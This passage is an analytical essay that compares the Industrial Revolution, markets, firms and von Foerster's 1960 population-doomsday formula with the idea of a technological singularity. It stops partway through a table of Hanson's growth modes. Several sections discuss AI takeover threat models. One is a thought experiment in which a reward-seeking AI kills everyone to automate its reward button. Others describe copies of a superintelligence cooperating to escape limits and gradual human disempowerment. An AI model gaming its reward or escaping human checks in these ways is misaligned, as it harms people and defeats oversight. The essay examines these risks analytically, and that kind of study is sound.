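In 1817 the economist David Ricardo described how growth might end. A rising population needs more food, so farmers plough poorer land and grain becomes more expensive. Landlords collect higher rents, employers have to raise wages so that workers can still buy enough bread, and profits fall until nobody has a reason to invest more. Economists call the result the stationary state. Ricardo allowed that better farming and imported grain could postpone it, and they did so for longer than he had reason to expect. Parliament repealed the tariffs on grain in 1846, railways and steamships brought wheat from the American prairies, and by 1894 wheat in Britain cost less than half what it had in the early 1870s.

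John Stuart Mill also expected a stationary state. He wrote in 1848 that the richest countries would soon reach it if invention stopped and they no longer sent capital abroad, and he thought life in that state might be rather pleasant. In a passage that DeLong quotes, he doubted whether machines had yet "lightened the day's toil of any human being". But output per head kept growing. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) estimates that it grew by about 1.03% a year from 1822 to 1913, fast enough to nearly double in the 65 years after Mill wrote.

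Both men attached conditions to their forecasts and gave no dates, so nobody can check how accurate they were. The economist William Stanley Jevons was more precise. His 1865 book on coal extrapolated the recent growth in British consumption, about 3.5% a year, or a doubling every twenty years. This gave 117.9 million tons for 1871, and The Spectator reported in December 1872 that the official figure was 117.35 million. The same calculation gave about 500 million tons for 1911 and 2.5 billion for 1961, according to the economist John Kay's rounded figures. British mines produced about 270 million tons in 1911 and under 200 million in 1961.

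Jevons used the later figures to show that such growth could not last, so it would be unfair to call them failed predictions. In the preface to *The Coal Question*, he called the mines "literally inexhaustible" but warned that fuel would become expensive. He thought that within a century at most, rising mining costs would force production down and damage Britain's industrial lead. Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011) argues that he was right about the coal industry, and British output did peak in 1913. But he was wrong to dismiss petroleum as too scarce to replace coal, since oil and later natural gas kept the country supplied with energy after its coal output fell.

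Jevons could therefore predict six years ahead very well, and the broad course of one industry for much longer, but he missed the technology that mattered most to his conclusion, as we would expect from Popper's argument. Shalizi is right that long-range extrapolation failed, and DeLong's point about earlier centuries suggests that it had once worked better. In 1600, a villager who could not predict the next harvest could still predict fairly well how the village's grandchildren would plough, but by 1850 this was no longer possible.

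### How fast the change came

The Industrial Revolution was slow by the standards of anyone expecting an explosion. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, gives these growth rates for Britain:

| Period | Output, % a year | Output per hour worked, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 |
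| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 |

On these figures, an hour's work in 1830 produced only about a fifth more than in 1760. Crafts warns that estimates of hours are unreliable, but estimates of growth in output per head are also low. Broadberry estimates that output per head grew by 0.44% a year between the 1750s and the 1800s and by 0.74% between the 1800s and the 1850s. At those rates, it would take about 158 and 94 years to double.

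Output per head had grown slightly faster after the Black Death and in the late seventeenth century. But the population was falling in both periods, which left more land and equipment for each person, and that could not continue indefinitely. In the early nineteenth century, output per head rose even though the population was growing by more than 1% a year. Broadberry also finds that Britain had fewer and milder years of decline than before. The change was that growth lasted, which fits the idea of a threshold better than a sudden acceleration does.

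Technology spread slowly because the early versions were poor. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but according to Crafts, steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal for work that had taken 30 pounds in earlier engines, and by the early twentieth century engineers had cut this to 2 pounds. Steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, but 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870. Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years.

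Railways spread much faster. The first major line opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, including the main routes. Electricity took longer to reach homes and factories. David (1990) reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took about two more decades to reach half. According to Devine (1983), the full change in factories from steam and water power to electric motors on individual machines took place between 1880 and 1930.

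The Industrial Revolution could change particular people's lives much faster than it changed national averages. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers of cotton around 1830 and fewer than 50,000 by 1850, because power looms had taken most of their work. A weaver who learned the trade at fifteen could see most of its jobs disappear before turning forty. The country as a whole, though, changed over several generations, so people had time to respond.

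### How Britain regained some control

Parliament was slow to regulate factory labor. Richard Arkwright began building his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. In 1802 Parliament limited the working hours of pauper apprentices but provided no paid inspectors, and many mill owners ignored the law. In 1833 it barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors to enforce the rule. It set a ten-hour limit for women and teenagers in textile mills in 1847, 76 years after Arkwright started at Cromford.

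Towns took even longer to become safe to live in. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in labouring families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a fast-growing town has many young children and few old people. An act of 1848 allowed towns to set up health boards but required few to, and Parliament did not impose general duties on local authorities until 1875. London's last major cholera epidemic, in 1866, was worst in a part of the East End that engineers had not yet connected to the new sewers.

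Ignorance explains some of this delay, since doctors disagreed about how cholera spread, but it does not explain the delay over child labour, which official inquiries had described in detail by the early 1830s. The people being harmed had little power to stop it. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800, lifted the ban in 1824 and gave unions a secure legal status only in 1871. Most working men in towns could not vote until 1867, and most farm labourers could not until 1884. Women could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918, and then only if they were over 30 and met further conditions.

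Wages also rose very little in the early decades. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) attributes this mainly to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down while productivity rose. Factory laws could not have removed that pressure, but they could reduce the harm to children who had to work because their parents earned so little.

The struggle over control continued long after these reforms. DeLong describes people demanding that markets do less and other institutions do more. He credits later progress to a "shotgun marriage" between Hayek's market and the society that the economic historian Karl Polanyi wanted to protect from it, but he adds that it has not proved sustainable. People could therefore correct the course of industrial society, but they had to keep doing so, and the first corrections came too late for many who needed them.

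### Who understood the change and who could resist it

A defender of the break view can accept all of this and still deny that the Industrial Revolution was a singularity. People made every invention, and other people could learn how it worked. Sometimes the explanation came well after the machine, as when engineers used high-pressure steam for decades before physicists worked out, around 1850, why it saved coal. But once they had, an apprentice could study the explanation.

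During the Industrial Revolution, machines helped people make better machines. John Wilkinson's boring machine of 1774 cut cylinders accurate enough for Watt's engine, and one of Watt's first engines then blew air into Wilkinson's furnaces. This is an early form of the loop that Sullivan saw in chip design, but it could not run without people like Wilkinson and Watt. If engineers had stopped work, the engines would have kept running without getting any better, whereas Good's machines would go on improving without human engineers.

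A defender of the continuity view can reply that this describes industrialisation from the point of view of those who ran it. For many colonised peoples, it came from outside and they could not stop it. In 1882 the British government of India removed its remaining duties on imported cotton cloth, which helped Lancashire's mills. When it restored a duty in the 1890s to raise revenue, it also taxed cloth from Indian mills so that they would gain no advantage. Indian weavers and mill owners had no vote on either decision. Armed resistance could be hopeless. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 people in a morning and lost fewer than 50.

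These people lost far more control than Lancashire's weavers did, and some did not regain it until the middle of the twentieth century. But they seldom lost it because they couldn't understand industry. Indian businessmen were running cotton mills in Bombay by the late 1850s. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, but it had a railway by 1872 and defeated Russia in a modern war in 1905. Colonised peoples faced other human beings, whose methods they could copy and whose aims they could understand, and many eventually drove their colonisers out.

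The reply therefore shows that a loss of control does not require superhuman intelligence. This is a good argument against treating loss of control as unique to a singularity, but it is not very reassuring about a real one. If people with ordinary minds and better weapons could dominate others for a century, a difference in intelligence might make domination harder to resist or reverse.

Of the five tests, the Industrial Revolution comes closest to meeting those for pace and foresight. Growth was slow, but British institutions still lagged behind it by decades, and the distant economic future became much harder to predict than it had been in 1600. The result on control is mixed, because British society regained a good deal of it while many colonised peoples had almost none for generations. The Industrial Revolution fails the other two tests, because informed people could understand what was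 happening and industry needed human beings at every stage. Those two tests matter most to Vinge and Good, so Shalizi's example does not show that the event they describe has already happened.

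## Markets, firms and bureaucracies as systems beyond any person's grasp

Nineteenth-century industry needed people at every stage, but nobody directed the whole of it, and the same is true of a modern economy. Some writers conclude that markets, firms and government departments are intelligences greater than our own, and that people have long lived among them. If they are right, a superintelligent machine would belong to a familiar class.

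### How a price passes on knowledge that nobody holds

In the 1930s and 1940s, economists argued over whether a government could plan an entire economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) replied that a planner's main problem would be getting the facts. Economists had already worked out what to do with complete information, but nobody has it. Much of the information needed is local and short-lived, such as the fact that a certain machine is idle or that a cargo ship has room in its hold. Statistics omit these details because they lump together goods that differ in place and quality.

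Hayek's example was tin, illustrated here with invented figures. Tin costs $20 a kilogram when a flood closes a mine that produced 300 tonnes a year. Buyers who can't get their usual supply offer more, and the price rises until other people have made up the 300 tonnes by producing more or using less.

| Who responds | What they know | Price at which it pays | Tin added or freed, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
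| Scrap dealers | The cost of recovering tin from old solder | $25 | 120 |
| A cannery | The cost of coating cans with lacquer | $26 | 100 |
| The owner of a disused mine | The cost of reopening it | $28 | 80 |

The cannery makes 200 million cans a year and puts half a gram of tin on each. At $20 a kilogram the tin costs 1 cent a can, while lacquer would cost 1.3 cents, so lacquer becomes cheaper only when tin passes $26. At $28 the whole 300 tonnes is accounted for and the price stops rising. A maker of circuit boards, which needs 2 grams of tin for the solder on each board, now pays 5.6 cents instead of 4. It has no good substitute, so it keeps buying. Meanwhile the cannery's lacquer supplier needs more resin, which raises costs for a paint firm that uses the same resin.

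None of these people has to know about the flood. They would all have done the same things if a new type of battery had created 300 tonnes of extra demand instead, and Hayek thought it very significant that the cause makes no difference. He compared producers to an engineer watching a few dials, and called it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people could use less of a scarce material without anyone ordering them to.

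This is good evidence that an economy uses more knowledge than any person has, but weaker evidence of superhuman thought. Hayek said it was "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could have reached the same solution. Each step in the tin example is simple arithmetic, and a patient reader could follow them all. But nobody could collect the figures from every mine, cannery and scrapyard in the world before they went out of date.

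Hayek found the same pattern in language and in most inherited customs, which people use without knowing why they work. People relied on both before writing existed, so relying on something one doesn't understand is not enough for a singularity.

Because buyers respond to the price without seeing its cause, they can also respond to a high price when there is no shortage. In the early 1980s the International Tin Council, a body of producing and consuming countries, bought large amounts of tin to keep the price up. Manufacturers used less tin even though it was piling up in warehouses. The council ran out of money in October 1985, and the price soon fell by about half. People had managed this market badly for years, and afterwards they could easily explain what had gone wrong.

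Governments can steer markets more successfully when they set a rule and leave the details to others. The European Union banned lead in most electronic goods from July 2006, and manufacturers turned to solder that was more than 95% tin. The legislators did not need to know how each factory would make the change. Hayek wanted people to be able to use resources "beyond the span of the control of any one mind", and he considered that an achievement. A continuity theorist who considers it a loss of control has to explain who lost control, since nobody ever controlled a large economy in such detail.

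In his essay, Hayek also denied that economic totals are fairly steady simply because small surprises cancel out. He argued that goods keep arriving because people make new arrangements every day, and one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver. If he is right, part of what seems to be natural stability comes from people correcting problems, and it might not continue if they stopped.

### Firms as superhuman minds

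Damien Sullivan, who joined Finney and colleagues in the 1998 email discussion of Vinge's idea, applied a similar argument to firms. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet firms had produced both, so he concluded that people can already create superintelligences. He did not think a firm had a superhuman consciousness. Its chief executive is an ordinary person, but she bases her decisions on more analysis than anyone could do alone, and the decisions have consequences too complex for anyone to work out.

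Sullivan pictured Western society as an ocean of minds connected by language, writing and prices. Large organisations form in it for particular tasks, as they did for the Second World War and the Moon landings, and break up afterwards. He thought that connecting people's brains directly would transform individual lives, perhaps to the point where "individual" no longer meant much. Above that level, he expected the same type of process the West already had, only more efficient, with cheaper training and perhaps more honesty.

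The 747 shows how much organisation can add to individual ability. It has about six million parts, roughly half of them fasteners, and nobody could design them all in a lifetime. But each part once had an engineer who could explain it, and other engineers can check the explanation against the drawings and test records. So the design is too large for one person to produce or remember, but it is not beyond human understanding.

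People can also fail to combine knowledge that is divided in this way. Boeing fitted its 737 MAX with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The regulator's engineers had lacked a full account of how the system worked, but investigators later produced one that newspaper readers could follow.

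Stross (2017), a science-fiction novelist, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". A corporation is artificial, but the law lets it own property and go to court as a person can. It pursues goals, and it outlasts its employees, whom it replaces much as a body replaces its cells. Whatever its purpose, it must also bring in money or it will fail. AI researchers call this pattern, in which agents with very different final goals pursue the same intermediate ones, "instrumental convergence".

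Critics of the singularity have long and often compared corporations to AI. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* starts with a thought experiment about an AI that people reward by pressing a button when it answers correctly. The AI works out that it could get more presses by killing everyone and automating the button. A firm's profits are like the button presses because they often accompany serving people but are not the same as serving them.

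Stross gives the example of cars. Manufacturers, oil companies, road builders and insurers all gain when people drive more, and road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, although none of these businesses wants the deaths. Regulation often arrives late. He complains that the EU's website cookie rule came only in 2011, though it would have been useful in the mid-1990s, and that a European court took until 2017 to rule that Uber, founded in 2009, was a taxi service.

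He also credits governments with making cars much safer and, at least in theory, cleaner. Seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and now they are. So his slow AIs are hard to control, but people have repeatedly changed what they do. He does not think they amount to a singularity, and he dismisses the idea of a singularity as Christianity in disguise. He expects the law to do even worse against "true AIs" that change too fast for it, which suggests that the slowness of corporations has been some protection.

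### Language models as social technology

Cosma Shalizi's idea that markets and bureaucracies were the inhuman systems of an earlier singularity has since become part of a wider argument about language models. In 2023 he and the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote in The Economist that people had lived with such monsters for centuries. *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, a 2025 paper in Science that they wrote with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, compares large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use what others have learned. On this view, it is as mistaken to think of a large model mainly as an intelligent agent as it would be to think of a library that way.

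Language models are fairly close to prices as Hayek described them. A price condenses what many people know about tin into one number, and a language model condenses what many people have written into something that can answer questions. Both lose a good deal of information. But a price does not act, and since 2025 companies have increasingly used language models in agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The library comparison fits these agents less well.

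In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that it is almost certainly wrong to expect a single mind to improve itself until it far surpasses everyone. In their account, earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of joining minds together. Primates that lived in larger groups became more intelligent. Language then allowed knowledge to build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy allowed institutions to plan further ahead than their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

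They think the next explosion has already begun, and they expect it to grow like a city, with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents working together. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. They therefore want researchers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They compare this to a courtroom, where the roles of judge and attorney matter more than who fills them.

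Part of their evidence comes from reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers report something like a debate among several points of view in two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and call it a "society of thought". When they encouraged this kind of conversation, the models did better on hard problems, so it seems to be a cause of the models' accuracy. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made models more conversational.

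This finding supports the claim that good reasoning resembles a discussion. It gives much less support to the claim that people will remain part of that discussion. If one model can hold it alone, an organisation may no longer need a group of people to get the benefit of disagreement. Evans and colleagues say that humans stay in the loop, but a system can be social without including us. They also expect most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion to be non-biological, which is a larger change than the comparison with a city suggests, because cities have always consisted of people.

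The Sumerian example has a similar weakness. The accounts let a city do more than any scribe could, but that does not make them intelligent in the sense relevant to Vinge or Good. It would still take a scribe to notice that the categories were out of date and invent better ones.

### Does the resemblance prove anything?

In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, the writer Ted Chiang argued that billionaires who fear superintelligent AI are picturing capitalism without recognising it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted most of the comparison. Evolution favours whatever reproduces and markets favour whatever makes money, but neither selects for everything people value. The people at Facebook know that friendship matters, but the company has little incentive to use that knowledge.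 A superintelligence might also know what people value and have little incentive to act on it.

Alexander objected to drawing a conclusion about AI from the resemblance. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, he argued, but nobody would infer that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build another kind. He also disputed Chiang's account of where the fear came from, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worked out the theory before technology billionaires took it up. Several commenters replied that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and had not claimed that AI was safe. That seems a fair defence of Chiang, but it means his essay offers little support for the continuity view.

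A firm and a superintelligence might both pursue goals that nobody quite chose, and still differ in speed, in ability or in whether people could stop them. Similarly, fusion on Earth would be the same physical process as fusion in the sun, but a working fusion power plant would be new in ways that matter to anyone who pays for electricity or lives next door.

### What a firm gains from more people

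*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, gives a more detailed reply. It separates tasks that people can divide among themselves from tasks that they cannot. Designing an aircraft is mostly the first type, so Boeing can do it far better than any engineer alone. Playing Go is the second type. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have chosen its best player, but would probably not have played much better than that player, and so would have lost to the world champion. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves.

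Simple arithmetic shows why extra workers run out of usefulness. Take a project of which nine-tenths can be shared out, while the remaining tenth has to be done in order because each step depends on the last. With *n* equally able workers, it goes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*n*)

times as fast as with one. A hundred workers make it about nine times as fast, and no number of workers can make it more than ten times as fast, even if they waste no time in meetings. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one would speed up both parts, and would finish in a thousandth of the time.

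Extra people can also help with a problem that can't be divided among them, because one of them may happen to solve it. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of finding the answer, and the others can recognise it, the chance that somebody succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand people have a 63% chance of success and five thousand have a 99% chance. Hiring more people can therefore help with a hard problem, but not with one that no member has any chance of solving, because when *p* is zero, the chance of success stays at zero.

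Bostrom's terms help describe this limit. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* explains that he distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and that corporations come closest to the collective kind. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares being more intelligent to being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. In this comparison, a firm is mainly like the baker who bakes more cakes. Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for groups far more capable than any that exist, so on his definition Boeing is an impressive collective intelligence but not a superintelligence.

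AISafety.info compares ten thousand average physicists with one Einstein. The example is appealing but untested, and history does not fully support it. The mathematician David Hilbert was very close to the equations of general relativity in November 1915, when Einstein published them. Einstein's contemporaries may have needed less help than the example suggests, though Hilbert was far from average.

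Mathematics offers a better test of whether a group can have a thought that no member has. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its original proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles by about a hundred people, and possibly nobody has read all of it. In one sense, then, mathematicians collectively know why the theorem is true, though no single mathematician does. But every page had to make sense to someone, and the group could be slow to fix problems in how the pieces fit together. Leaders of the project declared the proof finished in the early 1980s, although one large gap remained until 2004.

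A firm or a profession can carry out a line of reasoning too long for any one member to follow, but a person must still be able to grasp each step. The same is true of Sullivan's 747. It would not be true of Vinge's strong superhumanity, which would involve single steps that no person could take, so a group of people taking smaller steps is not an example of it.

Supporters of the comparison can answer that an organisation includes its computers. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a LessWrong post, defines organisations this way and counts them as intelligent because they are so effective at achieving their goals. It also reports an objection from the AI-risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser that organisations are less versatile than people. This objection seems weak for a very large firm, which can hire a composer if it needs a symphony, although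 the symphony will be only as good as the composer. If the firm instead uses software that composes better than any person, the superhuman ability comes from the software, and the organisation is no longer an example of what people can do together.

### Other limits on firms

Arbital lists further differences, some more convincing than others. Firms often make mistakes that outsiders can see. When a company announces a foolish plan, its share price may fall immediately because investors understand the plan better than the managers do. People would have much more trouble finding errors in the strategy of a mind that was better at strategy than they were.

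The same example shows that a market can do something a firm cannot. Arbital accepts that the share prices of large companies are "efficient", meaning roughly that nobody can reliably predict where they are wrong. The market does better than almost any person on that narrow question by combining the judgements of people who disagree. This is probably the best existing case of a human group producing a superhuman answer. But the answer is a single number, and the market cannot use it to draw up a plan.

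A company also has little power to improve the minds it uses. It can train its staff and buy them computers, but it cannot redesign their brains, and reorganising often creates more paperwork. A hospital can treat more illnesses than any of its doctors can, but it cannot copy its best surgeon. *Superintelligence 5* points out that people could edit digital minds easily, copy them and perhaps let them share memories. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* makes the related point that humans have no division between software and hardware.

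Companies also face rivals, governments and customers of roughly equal ability, and the people in charge feel those pressures personally. An executive who had a competitor killed would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to the shareholders. A firm's employees would presumably refuse to help with a plan that ended in their own deaths. Arbital suggests that a superintelligent machine might escape all these limits, because its copies could cooperate perfectly and a two-month lead over its rivals could become decisive. Whether such a lead would be decisive depends on whether extra intelligence keeps producing large gains. But every firm so far has had employees who can refuse orders, and a machine that replaced them would remove that limit whether or not it was superintelligent.

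### A system that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that markets and states have served people fairly well partly because they could not work without human labour and consent. If AI takes over more and more of the work, markets and states will depend less on people, who may then lose influence without any machine seizing power or any single recognisable turning point.

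People now influence large systems in ways that don't require them to understand the whole system. A firm needs workers, so it pays wages, and people spend those wages on things they want, which gives other firms a reason to make those things. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and has often had to offer them something in return. Staff can also resign, tell a newspaper what their employer is doing, or strike, which a factory worker in 1900 could do without having a theory of industrial capitalism.

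The tin market shows how a system could keep working while its results changed. If the missing 300 tonnes had gone to an automated factory that builds mining robots, sells them to automated mines and buys metal from those mines, the price of tin would still have risen to $28, as it did after the flood. The cannery would still have switched to lacquer, but its customers would have gone without tin so that machines could make more machines. Hayek's mechanism would have worked as he described, because it passes on the bids of whoever has money and works equally well whether or not the bidders are people.

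In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagined an economy in which robots replace the workers and software then replaces the corporations' own decision-making. The result resembles a strategy game in which a player mines resources to build weapons, then uses them to conquer territory with more resources. He admitted that he had probably gone too far. Firms today have owners, who generally want to spend some of the profit. The cycle would close completely only if the owners lost their claim on that money or used it only for more machines.

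One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people might keep their influence as owners and voters after they are no longer needed as workers, as pensioners already do. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote and the law protects their savings. Norway gets much of its wealth from oil and gas, which need few workers, yet it has remained a democracy with excellent public services.

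But Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still needs its people to run the rest of the economy. Equatorial Guinea became rich in oil in the 1990s under a president who has held power since 1979, and most of its people gained little. The comparison suggests that good institutions can survive a fall in the need for labour if they already exist, but the wealth will not create them. Pensioners depend on human police, judges and tax officials to enforce their claims. If machines did those jobs too, the security of those claims would depend on whether the machines followed the law.

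Being needed is not enough to protect people; they must also be able to withhold their labour. Plantation owners in the Americas depended entirely on enslaved workers but gave them almost nothing, because the owners could punish anyone who refused to work. Kulveit and colleagues' qualifier "partly" is therefore important, because dependence on human work has been only one of several protections for human interests. Without it, people would have to rely more on property law and the vote. No large society has tried to manage without most people's work, so nobody knows how well those would protect them.

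The continuity view is right about individual ignorance. Nobody fully understands a modern economy, and adding more machines would make it harder to understand only in degree, as a 747 is harder to understand than a bicycle. Greater speed is also a difference of degree, although enough of it could leave people no time to correct mistakes. A mind whose individual steps no person could follow would differ in kind from any firm, and the success of firms is not evidence for or against the possibility of such a mind.

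The need for people can fall one job at a time, but its disappearance would be a change in kind. Even the most powerful company now needs people who are willing to work for it, and they can stop it by refusing to work. They would lose that power once no job in the system required a person.

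## Accelerating growth and the population forecast for 13 November 2026

People can stop a firm by refusing to work for it, and in the late twentieth century they stopped world population growth from accelerating by having fewer children. On one reading of the figures, it had been accelerating for two thousand years.

The best-known forecast of where that acceleration would lead appeared in the journal Science in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, calculated that if population kept growing as it had for two millennia, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them to

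*N* = (1.79 × 10¹¹) / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. The 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke, but the fit was real.

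| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate in the formula, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1994 | 5.64 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4 |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that world population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says it fell behind about a year earlier, a small difference for figures this rough. Both dates make the formula look more accurate than it was. The formula required the growth rate to keep rising, but actual growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed. By the late 1970s it was below the rate the formula required, and population stayed above the curve for so long afterwards only because it had built up a lead.

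### Why the fit held and then broke

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until crowding slows them. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can find better ways of feeding itself. In their formula, the percentage growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population, so doubling the population about doubles the rate.

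Accelerating growth requires a feedback loop in which more people improve technology and better technology supports a larger population. For most of history, better technology increased the population because better-fed families raised more children who survived. Technology kept improving, but this effect failed in one country after another as people became richer and better educated and gained access to contraception. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

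In a 2026 essay in Science, described by Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. Someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000. The mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen makes a similar point in an interview relayed by the Slovenian report *'Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026'*. He says the picture was right just as it stopped being right, and that nobody in 1960 could have known this.

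Biology would eventually have stopped the accelerating growth. Women aged 15 to 49 make up about a quarter of the world's population, so growth of 14% a year would require each of them to have a baby roughly every twenty months. But birth rates fell decades before anything forced them to. The 1960 paper had proposed holding population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, with families of just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep population in check. If so, he was broadly right about the outcome, although nobody directed it. China punished many couples for having a second child, but births also fell steeply in countries that did not use coercion.

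### How growth can reach infinity

The general form of such a process is

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*p*,

where *I* is the growing quantity, *c* is a constant and the exponent *p* measures how strongly past growth speeds up further growth. If *p* equals 1, growth is exponential, meaning that the percentage rate never changes. If *p* is below 1, the percentage rate falls as *I* increases, although *I* still grows without limit as long as *p* is constant. If *p* exceeds 1, the percentage rate keeps rising, and a quantity that starts at *I*₀ reaches infinity after a time of

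*I*₀^(1 − *p*) / (*c*(*p* − 1)).

This is hyperbolic growth, and the population formula is a case of it in which *p* is almost exactly 2.

Suppose that *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.05, so that growth begins at 5% a year whatever the value of *p*. With *p* = 2, the first doubling takes ten years. *I* is then growing at 10% a year, so the next doubling takes five years and the one after that takes two and a half. The series 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years.

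| Years from the start | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 19 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 12.3 | 148 | no value |

No population or economy can become infinite, so the date is only the latest by which the formula must fail. It is also hard to tell from early data whether growth is of the kind that would reach infinity in a finite time. With exponents of 0.9 and 1.1, *I* reaches 2.59 and 2.87 after twenty years, a gap that errors in estimates of ancient populations could easily hide. Yet only the process with the exponent of 1.1 ever reaches infinity, after 200 years.

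### Why a singularity can always look near

An exponential curve has no such date. On an ordinary graph it looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upwards near the right-hand edge, but where it seems to do so depends on where the graph ends. The same graph drawn a century earlier, with a suitable vertical scale, would have shown the same bend at what was then the present. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, made this objection to Kurzweil on his website, The Technium. He argued that the point at which exponential growth appears to reach infinity will always be "just about now", and that a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes will show a singularity at the present whatever it measures.

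In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that his metaphor referred to the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but large enough to make it difficult to see past, rather than to a point of infinity. This removes the infinity, but steady exponential growth still gives no more reason to put a horizon in 2045 than in 2025 or 2065. To single out a year, Kurzweil has to compare the curve with something outside it, such as the capacity of human brains, and the date then depends much more on that comparison than on the curve's shape.

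Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* argues that exponential growth is very common and doesn't make a quantity special. Modis goes further in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, arguing that every natural process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which levels off, and that growth beyond Kurzweil's supposed "knee" would be only about tenfold. Population has roughly followed an S-curve. But Kurzweil expects each method to level off and another to replace it, so Modis needs to show that the replacements will run out too.

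Kelly's objection does not apply to hyperbolic growth, because the date at which a hyperbola becomes infinite is the same for every observer. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict their doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates converged on a real feature of the past data, but all of these observers would have been wrong about 2026.

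### Hanson's growth modes

The history of world output can be read as a series of steps instead of one accelerating curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) found that estimates covering two million years fit three successive exponentials, which Hanson called hunting, farming and industry. Each enlarged the world economy by a factor of a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Bostrom gives Hanson's estimated doubling times for the three modes, which can be used to calculate the size of each jump.

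| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
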